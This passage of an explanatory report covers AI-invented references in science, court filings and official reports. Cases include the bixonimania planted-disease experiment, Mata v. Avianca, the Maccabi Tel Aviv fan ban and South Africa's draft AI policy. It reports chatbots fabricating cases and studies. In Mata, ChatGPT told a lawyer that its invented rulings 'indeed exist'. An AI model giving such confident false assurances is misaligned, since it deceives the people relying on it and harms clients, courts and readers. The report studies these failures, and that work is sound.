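Journal editors and senior academics have also been involved in such cases. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial that the editors of a higher education journal co-wrote. At least nine of its 31 references were to articles that don't exist or had the wrong journal or authors. Zhao and colleagues cite the case of a University of Hong Kong professor who stepped down as associate dean in December 2025 after a scandal over AI-generated references.

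### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, planted a falsehood and followed its spread. She had been teaching students how language models learn from the web and wanted an example they could trace. In early 2024, her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and darkens the skin around them.

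The team published two blog posts and then two preprints, in April and May 2024, and filled the preprints with warnings. The condition's name was itself a warning, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry. The listed lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which roughly means "lying loser", from a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. One title described the study as having "an r-BS design". The team also thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory on the USS Enterprise, named the Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder, and stated in one paper that all of it was made up.

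According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania, the invented disease, as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these failures are less striking because the questions named the disease, but other answers came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

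Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

She presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data, but the dates suggest that search played a larger part, at least at first. The earliest blog post dates from mid-March 2024, and chatbots were repeating its content in April. That is very little time for a new model to be trained on it, but a chatbot that searches the web could have found it the same day. Either way, the chatbots had a source and repeated its joke as fact, so they didn't fabricate anything in the strict sense.

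Real doctors then cited the second preprint, which has "r-BS design" in its title. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients at a hospital in northern India who had dark circles under their eyes, known medically as POM. They published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, in November 2024. In the discussion section, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and added that research on the mechanism was under way. The preprint is fourth in their reference list.

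The citation shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers read the preprint with any care. The authors could have found it through a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, about 16 months after publication, and the preprint server has removed both preprints. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026.

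Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, because a peer-reviewed journal had now named it. That is plausible, but it is her impression, not a measurement. The experiment followed a single invented word, with no comparison, so it can't show how often planted falsehoods spread this way. There is also no report of it harming a patient. The experiment shows that a falsehood can go from a blog to a chatbot and into a medical journal even when the people who planted it have labelled it as false.

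Planting a fake disease raises its own ethical problem. Osmanovic Thunström says the team consulted doctors and patients to keep the risk low, and that others could use the same method with worse intentions.

### The work of proving that nothing is there

Librarians encounter invented references when readers ask for works that don't exist and when they search the literature themselves. A hospital librarian told Retraction Watch that she expected fake references on the wider internet, but not in reputable scientific journals. The fabrications interfere with her work teaching staff how to judge sources and searching for the studies that inform patient care.

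A real book can usually be found in one search, but checking a fabricated one takes many, because each failed search could be due to a spelling mistake or a gap in the catalogue. The librarian who looked up her parent's four papers on naps would have spent most of her time on the fabricated one. She would need even longer if Google Scholar now lists it because someone has cited it.

In their audit, Sakai and colleagues had to examine ten papers by hand for each one they confirmed. In the *Lancet* audit, three reviewers who judged the same entries reached only moderate agreement, even with large databases to consult.

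Invented references are harder for archives to rule out than for libraries. A published article is listed in several indexes, but a letter or a case file may exist in a single copy, with no DOI and no title of its own. Many catalogues describe boxes or folders, not the documents inside. When a chatbot supplies a plausible description of a letter and a file number in the right format, the archivist can't dismiss it just because the catalogue doesn't list it, and may have to fetch the box. These searches leave archivists less time for readers who need real documents. The person who asked also loses time, and may go on believing that the letter exists.

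### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check the output. This evidence can be fabricated references or leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiment. Dietterich reasons that if authors haven't checked the output, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

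Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich announced the rule in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. Dietterich originally said that after the ban, authors could post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference had already accepted. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this applies in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and that three such papers are typically enough to lift the restriction. All co-authors who agreed to be listed normally share responsibility. In a collaboration of thousands of people, arXiv would leave it to the group to find and punish the person who posted the paper.

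Some academics consider a year too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomes the rule because she sees it as aimed at paper mills, not legitimate authors. But most of the affected papers have only a few fabricated references mixed in with sound ones, which looks more like carelessness than fraud. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties for this reason, and because the error may have come from a secondary source. They would rather give authors tools to check their references before submitting.

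Enforcement may be the bigger difficulty. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University, who studies research integrity, told Times Higher Education that arXiv's staff would have to judge every case and answer the appeals. If they pursue only some cases, authors may decide the risk is worth taking. If the 2025 rate at the language-technology conferences applied to everything arXiv received in October 2026, roughly 1,100 of that month's papers would contain a fabricated reference. arXiv has an algorithm that flags suspect papers, but Sigurðsson says such tools go out of date quickly as models change and users adapt.

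### Limits on what authors can post

The ban is one of several attempts to cope with the volume of submissions. Gault (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv have doubled in two years and that moderators can't keep up. In October 2026 arXiv began limiting authors to two submissions a month, and Gooding (2026) describes a debate over whether the limit should apply to everyone. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers that month. One month is too short to judge the cap, but it affects only the most prolific authors and doesn't prevent anyone from submitting a careful-looking paper with one invented reference.

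An earlier arXiv rule shows the risk of acting without data. arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, saying that language models were writing so many of them. It gave no figures, but *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) provides some. AI-generated text was more common in review papers, but the estimated number of AI-generated papers was almost six times higher among other kinds of papers because there are so many more of them. The rule could also remove up to half of the papers in the subfield of computers and society. These estimates depend on software that makes mistakes in detecting AI text, though a sixfold difference is large enough to allow for quite a few errors.

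### Corrections and automatic checks

Topaz told ThePrint in May 2026 that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged were still in the literature without a correction. His team wants publishers to check references automatically before publication and to screen what they have already published, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

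Automatic checks are inexpensive and can use existing databases, but how editors use the results matters more. At the language-technology conferences, 2,256 papers had exactly one suspect reference, and in 95% of them the checkers confirmed no fabrication, so an editor who rejected papers on that basis would usually be wrong. Requiring four suspect references would make the check much more reliable, but it would miss 80% of the affected papers. Editors would do better to send the list of suspect references back to the authors and ask for a link or a copy of each, which takes an honest author a few minutes.

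The bixonimania preprint would have passed even a perfect check of this kind. It was online under the title and authors that the Indian doctors gave, and it described the disease they cited it for.

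## Invented cases in court filings

In a lawsuit, the other side has good reason to look up every case a filing cites, whereas few readers of a journal article look up its references. Legal arguments rely on earlier rulings, so a lawyer who can show that a cited ruling doesn't exist weakens every argument that depends on it. The search is usually short because a US case citation says where the ruling is printed. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 in a series of federal appeal rulings. In a test in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a chatbot gave this citation for a case called In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, but the case on that page is Malcolm v. National Gypsum.

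Judges who find a false citation often describe it in a public ruling after hearing the filer's explanation, so these incidents are better documented than those in most other fields. The rulings are most reliable on whether the cited case exists and what the filer did when someone questioned the citation, and less reliable on which program produced it, because filers don't always know or admit this.

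### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York in August 2019. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and Mata had filed this lawsuit in February 2022. He had also sued in 2020, while Avianca was bankrupt, and his lawyers argued that the bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

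The lawyers needed authorities for that argument. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of rulings about AI-invented material, they had trouble finding federal cases through their limited research subscription and used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six rulings that don't exist, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and contained fabricated quotations.

Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases. The court couldn't find them either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies. When one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they "indeed exist" and were available in LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two main legal databases. This answer couldn't verify the cases because it came from the same process that had produced them. The lawyers then submitted what looked like copies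 of all but one of the rulings. ChatGPT had generated these too, including citations to more cases that don't exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel called the legal analysis in one of the fake rulings "gibberish".

In one of two rulings issued on 22 June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and ordered them to write to Mata and to every real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith mainly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. He relied on lawyers' existing duty to ensure their filings are accurate, and did not object to their using AI.

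The other ruling dismissed Mata's claim because the treaty's two-year limit had run out in 2021, and a bankruptcy does not extend it. The invented cases were therefore not the reason Mata lost, although people often tell the story as if they were.

### What the Charlotin database contains

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. A ruling qualifies if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on false AI-generated material. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, but Charlotin includes some rulings in which nobody confirmed that the filer had used AI.

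In May 2025, the database contained about 120 cases (beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* gives 121). By December, it had 712, and Charlotin was finding five or six a day, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. On 10 October 2026, it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 23 November 2026) gives the latest count, 2,334.

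Charlotin told Robert that the US share of 68% partly reflects how easy American court records are to search. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 entries for the United Kingdom. Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three in February 2025. The tracker uses looser rules than Charlotin's list and includes suspected and disputed cases.

Most of the people caught citing invented cases don't have a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, broke down Charlotin's US entries in October 2026. The second row of the table covers 50 consecutive rulings from 9 to 23 January 2026, 44 of them American.

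| Collection | People without a lawyer | Lawyers | Others or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, US entries (1,492) | 59% | 39% | 1% |
| Charlotin, January 2026 rulings (50) | 56% | 42% | 2% |
| Lee, UK entries (100) | 64% | 18% | 18% |

Of the 50 January rulings, 47 involved fabricated material, almost always a case that doesn't exist. Seventeen involved real material that the filer misrepresented, the legal equivalent of an unsupported citation. Ten involved false quotations, and two involved citations to decisions that a higher court had overturned. Many filings contained more than one kind of error. The number of unsupported citations is probably low more because they are hard to catch than because they are rare.

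Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined the lawyers involved in 114 US cases up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer responsible represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools, the second most common.

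Small firms make up most of the American legal profession, so these figures don't show that their lawyers make this error more often. Pfefferkorn suggests heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff as reasons, and both are plausible. Two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers also appear in the data, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions filings by prominent firms as late as April 2026.

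### Neither a rate nor a full count

Nobody knows how many court filings people have written with a chatbot, so the total number of filings with invented cases can't be turned into a rate. If AI use in law has doubled since 2025, that total could have doubled too, even if people are just as careful as before.

The total also misses filings that nobody checked, errors that the parties corrected quietly and rulings that Charlotin hasn't found. As UNC Law Library puts it, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". Counts also vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached its warning about invented citations to 889 rulings and Westlaw had attached a similar one to 797.

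Other entries may not belong in the total. For 321 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the database lists the AI tool only as "Implied", and for another 145 as "Unidentified". In one of the January cases, Mendez v. City of Topeka, the court didn't establish whether the brief contained any false citations. The entry relies on Charlotin's own checking software, which found at least two false citations.

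Not every entry records a punishment. Of the 50 January rulings, 21 ended in a warning and nine list no outcome. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries record a professional sanction. According to Robert, Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

### What clients and litigants lost

Clients can lose a case because of citations they never saw. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan ended a trademark lawsuit, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, because of the conduct of Affable Avenue's lawyer, Steven Feldman. Failla described three occasions when Feldman's filings had cited nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations. According to Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026), he kept responding to requests for corrections with documents containing more fake citations.

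*Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (Moreno, 2026) quotes Failla's conclusion that Feldman "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes". The penalty was a default judgment, which treats a defendant as if it had never contested the claim, so Affable Avenue lost without a decision on whether it had done anything wrong. This is the clearest case of harm to a client, because the false citations led directly to the defeat. The repetition mattered, however, and a single false citation would probably not have had the same result.

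*How GenAI is not yet ready for law* (Cringely, 2026) reports that an Oregon court fined a lead lawyer $15,500 and dismissed the clients' claims with prejudice, so they can't bring them again. Other clients have lost less. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from further representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after three filings with fictitious citations. Those plaintiffs presumably had to find another lawyer partway through their case. In an Israeli case in the database, Alami Nature Electricity v. Nof Ganusar, the side whose lawyer had cited an invented case won but did not recover its legal costs.

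Invented facts can do a different kind of damage from invented cases. State v. Sandoval reached the New Mexico Supreme Court in 2026 as an appeal from a murder trial in Las Cruces. According to Internet for Lawyers, which runs courses for the profession, the lawyer's brief referred to witnesses who don't exist and attributed invented testimony to at least one person who had really testified. Appeal judges work from the written record of the trial rather than hearing the witnesses again, and they expect the lawyers to describe that record accurately. The lawyer already had the trial transcripts and could have found the errors without a legal database. The inventions alone don't show that the appeal would otherwise have succeeded.

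People without a lawyer usually receive only a warning, as 16 of the 28 did in the January rulings, compared with five of the 21 lawyers. But Government Technology reports that a man in New Mexico, who apparently represented himself, had to pay $8,640 in sanctions after a judge found AI-generated errors in his filings. In Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association, a Maine case decided eight days before Mata, a plaintiff without a lawyer had cited two invented cases. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's legal fees and costs. The database records these outcomes together, and the complaint may have been dismissed for reasons other than the invented cases.

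In two other cases, Nunez v. American Airlines and Peters v. Banner Health, the database records recommendations to dismiss self-represented plaintiffs' claims with prejudice. Again, the database doesn't separate the effect of the invented cases from that of other weaknesses. Many people who represent themselves have weak claims, and chatbots may make this worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that someone who describes a dispute in everyday language, with mistaken ideas about the law, may get an answer based on those mistakes.

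People without a lawyer have the most to gain from chatbots. Most can't afford a lawyer, and Charlotin told Ochsner that AI has improved access to justice overall. But many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and have no Westlaw subscription to look up a doubtful one as a lawyer could.

Invented cases also harm the other side, whose lawyers have to search for them. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes New York judge Linda Kevins, who warned in January 2026 that citing fake cases wastes the opponent's money and the court's time, and may harm the judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. In a Social Security appeal in Arizona, three of the invented cases carried the initials of real judges of the same court, according to Cronkite News (2025). The judge found that 12 of the 19 cases in the brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported".

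Charlotin also told AFP that lawyers who cite invented cases sometimes win anyway, because they were right about the law. This makes it harder to attribute a defeat to false citations. The case may have been lost already, or the judge may find the real authorities without the lawyer's help.

### When an invented case enters a ruling

An invented case does the most damage if a judge relies on it, because other courts may follow the ruling. In Georgia, a trial judge's order in a divorce dispute, Shahid v. Esaam, relied on two cases that don't exist. The state's Court of Appeals threw out the order in June 2025. UNC Law Library also lists "at least one judge" among those who have cited false authorities, but such cases seem rare. Of the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database, only about 20 involve anyone other than lawyers and people representing themselves, and those 20 include experts and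 prosecutors as well as judges.

The Mata ruling itself briefly put an invented case into the legal databases. Castel attached the text of Varghese as an appendix, watermarked with an instruction not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis imported the text automatically and added links to the cases it cited, and some of those links led to other fake cases. Within days, both companies had replaced the text with an image that nobody could search or click. Three years later, only one other court had cited Varghese, as an example of the danger.

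### Rules, fines and deterrence

US courts mostly punish false citations under rules that predate chatbots. In federal court, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that reasonable research supports its legal arguments, regardless of who or what drafted it. Some courts have added specific requirements. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and their citations are accurate. Texas has proposed a similar requirement, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a statement about AI use but decided against it.

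The median penalty is $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that record an amount. The largest is $110,204 in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, apparently the same Oregon dispute. These amounts include the other side's legal fees. Judges consider how many citations were false, whether the filer kept submitting them after a warning and whether the filer admitted the error promptly, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The court said lesser penalties might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they corrected the filing.

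Correcting a filing may not remove all its errors. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking its citations. The corrected version removed the quotation marks from the fabricated quotations but still described the cases wrongly.

In June 2025, the High Court in England ruled on two cases of invented authorities together, in a decision known as Ayinde. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. The court also said that guidance to lawyers was not enough without further action by the profession's leaders. Seventeen months later, a senior Crown prosecutor had to explain a nonexistent case to the same court, and the judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory".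 *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian as understanding that the case came from an AI answer during an internet search.

It is hard to tell whether publicity and modest fines deter people, but they clearly haven't stopped the problem. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping in 2023 that publicity about Mata would "inoculate" lawyers. Vaquill's count of US entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of the rise must come from wider use of chatbots and from judges and opponents who now know what to look for. But five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's data appear in more than one case, and one of them appears in four cases within 30 days.

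Recorded cases fell over the first three quarters of 2026, but delays in adding rulings to the database may account for much of the decline. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases from the first quarter, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, with 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline more to better AI tools than to fear of punishment. In late January 2026, the database had 912 cases, at least 50 of them from that month, so at most 862 dated from earlier years. By October, according to the figures in *Commit or Abstain?*, it had 939 from those years, so Charlotin had added at least 77 older rulings since January. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

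Evidence on whether newer models invent fewer cases is mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a study by the Princeton researchers Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson, tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on the same 92 requests for legal documents. The share of case citations that were invented or had the wrong name fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The study covers no models from the past year, so it doesn't rule out the improvement that Charlotin describes.

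Garner, who writes about legal language for the American Bar Association's magazine, points out that no survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations. Without one, a fall in recorded incidents could be due to better tools, more careful lawyers or judges who have stopped writing about every incident.

Automatic checking could catch false citations before a judge has to. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compare citations with real court records. In the Princeton team's test, an agent running on GPT-5 caught 84.4% of planted errors, but its overall score, which also counts false alarms, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A clerk can use such a tool to decide what to check, but a court shouldn't fine anyone based on its warnings alone.

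### Old carelessness with a new tool

Some researchers doubt that invented cases are a new problem. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in citations that fail to identify a real case. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports that roughly 6% of citations were defective in every year, including those before ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn writes that lawyers have always made mistakes under pressure and that AI has given them "a new way to make those errors". Invented citations also predate ChatGPT. *Who Checks the Citations?* mentions a 2009 federal ruling that discusses one.

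The 6% figure is useful because it covers filings in general, not just those that courts chose to discuss. It also shows why a defective citation is poor evidence of AI use. But it can't rule out an increase in invented cases. If lawyers file a million citations in a year and 60,000 are defective, another 1,000 invented by chatbots would raise the share only from 6% to 6.1%. That change would be hard to detect in a study that can't separate invented cases from other defects. The data also end in 2025, while more than half of the cases in Charlotin's database date from 2026.

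The comparison with older errors has another weakness. Many defective citations have only a wrong digit or a misspelled name, and Sobel and colleagues note that imperfect citations often still work. A reader who finds the wrong case on page 659 can usually find the right one by searching for its name. A search for Varghese v. China Southern Airlines turns up no such case, so the lawyer or clerk has to keep searching, like a librarian looking for an invented book. Even if chatbots add few errors to the total, each invented case can therefore take more work to resolve than a typing mistake. Chatbots also let someone with no legal training produce a long brief full of invented cases in minutes.

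Sobel and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that courts should judge false citations in the same way, whatever produced them. The Nebraska Supreme Court did this in State v. Smith on 4 December 2026, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports. A lawyer cited two cases that don't exist in her brief for a criminal appeal. She admitted that she hadn't checked them properly and couldn't explain how they got there, but denied using generative AI to write that part. Without determining where the cases came from, the court struck them and the arguments that depended on them from the brief, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

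## Invented studies and events in official reports and books

Unlike a court filing, an official report usually has no opponent looking up its sources. Its first readers are colleagues and partner bodies, who tend to assume that the department or police force behind it has checked its facts. In England and South Africa, two false claims of this kind led to parliamentary hearings, so officials had to explain in public how the errors got through.

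### A match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa hosted the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no Maccabi supporters in the stadium. Birmingham's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others advise on events at sports grounds, had told Villa on 16 October to give the visitors no tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. The ban caused a national row and several inquiries, including one by members of Parliament on the Home Affairs Committee, who published their report as *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

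After the criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider the question, and the police wrote a report for it. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

In a letter to the committee, the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), traced the claim to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The force's intelligence manager had used it on 5 September to research when Maccabi last played in the country. The silver commander, the officer who planned the operation, received the result by email that day and noted it in his plan. The intelligence manager also presented it at a meeting of senior officers on 17 September. It then went into the written report, dated 23 October, and nobody had looked up the fixture in the intervening seven weeks. Guildford's letter includes neither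 the query nor Copilot's answer, so it is unclear whether the program misread a web page or answered without consulting one.

Guildford had told the committee on 1 December 2025 that the false match came from "social media scraping", and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he said that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He learned on 9 January that Copilot was the source, and corrected his evidence in a letter three days later.

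The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally. The use of Copilot was unauthorized, and nobody had told him about it before the January hearing, although others in the force knew by then. But the committee had asked him about AI in December, and it criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out whether it had been used. By the time anyone asked about the claim, it had passed through an email, a plan, a meeting and a report, and looked like any other police research.

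### How much the match contributed to the ban

Andy Cooke's (2026) letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, is the fullest account of the errors. Cooke was the chief inspector of constabulary, and his team collected about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. Guildford told the inspectors that the force had not used AI for the report, but another interviewee told them that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot.

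The letter lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. Most concern disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
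| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The false match probably had very little effect on the ban. The sentence about it mentions no violence, so even a real match would have been a weak reason to exclude anyone. It also appeared in the written report eight days after the group had decided. Cooke watched recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October. The second came just before the decision, and he found that it contained none of the errors in the later report. But he adds that the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they chose what to recommend.

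Other output from Copilot may have mattered more. The force had first planned to admit Maccabi's supporters, and its view of events in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" that changed its mind. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of these claims were in a letter that a senior officer sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban, after the chair had asked for a clearer rationale.

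It is hard to tell which of the claims in that letter came from Copilot. For example, the committee lists the figure of 2,000 Dutch officers among the letter's questionable information, some of which came from an AI search, but Cooke found the same figure in the force's own records of what the Dutch commanders had told it. People also introduced errors, such as the later figure of 5,000, which Guildford admitted was a "professional assumption".

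The force also had reasons that didn't depend on a chatbot. It had credible intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, and Dutch police had told the force they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The committee accepted that the risk of disorder was real. The group might have imposed the same ban even if nobody had used Copilot.

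Cooke blames confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The force overstated the part that Maccabi's supporters had played in Amsterdam, and presented its case so strongly that the group had little choice but to agree. He found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation. Confirmation bias explains the exaggerated claims about violence better than it explains the West Ham match, which did not help the force's case and whose inclusion suggests that nobody checked it. Some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report.

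On 14 January 2026, the day Cooke's letter came out, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days. According to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), she objected that the force had sought only evidence that supported the ban it wanted, so the false match was at most part of the reason he left.

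The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC (2026), which investigates police misconduct, continued to examine Guildford's actions after he left. In August 2026, it announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may end without disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC also says the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision" to ban the supporters. The original decision came before that report, so this can only be true of the group's second look at the question.

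### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's government published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) and gave the public 60 days to comment. The 86-page draft describes its preparation as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based". On 26 April, the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained works that don't exist.

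By then, the draft had been through most of the government. *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the stages the draft had passed by late February. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reported which stages were still planned.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of its social and economic impact | By 24 February | Passed |
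| Groups of directors-general, the officials who run departments | By 24 February | Agreed |
| Council of economic ministers, then a cabinet committee | Planned for March | Went on to the full Cabinet |
| Cabinet | 25 March and 1 April | Approved for public comment |
| Minister's notice and acting director-general's foreword | 9 April | Published the next day |

Any of these readers could have looked up a reference, but each could assume that somebody else had. Malatsi later told Parliament that nothing had raised a red flag at any stage and that his office had not verified the references one by one, according to the technology news site ITWeb.

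On 24 April, an organization called Article One wrote to the minister about problems in the draft. The next day, News24 published *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Its reporters had checked all 67 references and concluded that at least six were invented, and they listed five. Editors at three real journals told News24 that they had published no such article or could not find it. A fourth article was missing from the cited issue of the *Journal of African Law*, and the fifth was attributed to an "AI Policy Journal" that doesn't seem to exist. The editors' answers are better evidence than a failed database search, because an editor knows what a journal has published.

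The six invented references are 9% of the 67 entries, but 28 of those entries are submissions that companies, public bodies and individuals sent to the government about an earlier version. If all six are among the other 39, about 15% of the works that the department cited from elsewhere don't exist. The number may be higher, since News24 could not settle every case. All five published examples have titles in quotation marks and no link or DOI, as do two other journal references in the list. Those two aren't necessarily invented, but it would be sensible to check them next. Another entry combines two different works, which suggests that nobody had proofread the list.

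Malatsi told Parliament that "at least up to a maximum of six" references were AI hallucinations, according to the news site iAfrica. News24 had given six as the minimum.

### What officials admitted about ChatGPT

When he withdrew the draft, Malatsi called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by the government news agency, SAnews. A month later, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee that two officials, by then suspended, had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. It is still an inference, however, that ChatGPT invented the references.

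Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports another explanation from Jordan-Dyani, who traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish as background material. When the committee's chair asked whether the invented references had entered the policy from that document, she would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way.

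The references seem unlikely to have been copied directly from a Chilean document. Four of the five examples that News24 published have "South Africa" in the title and the fifth has "Africa", and a Chilean document would have little reason to cite them. A chatbot that translated the document or adapted it for South Africa could have replaced Chilean references with invented local ones. That would be consistent with both of Jordan-Dyani's statements, but nobody has shown that it happened.

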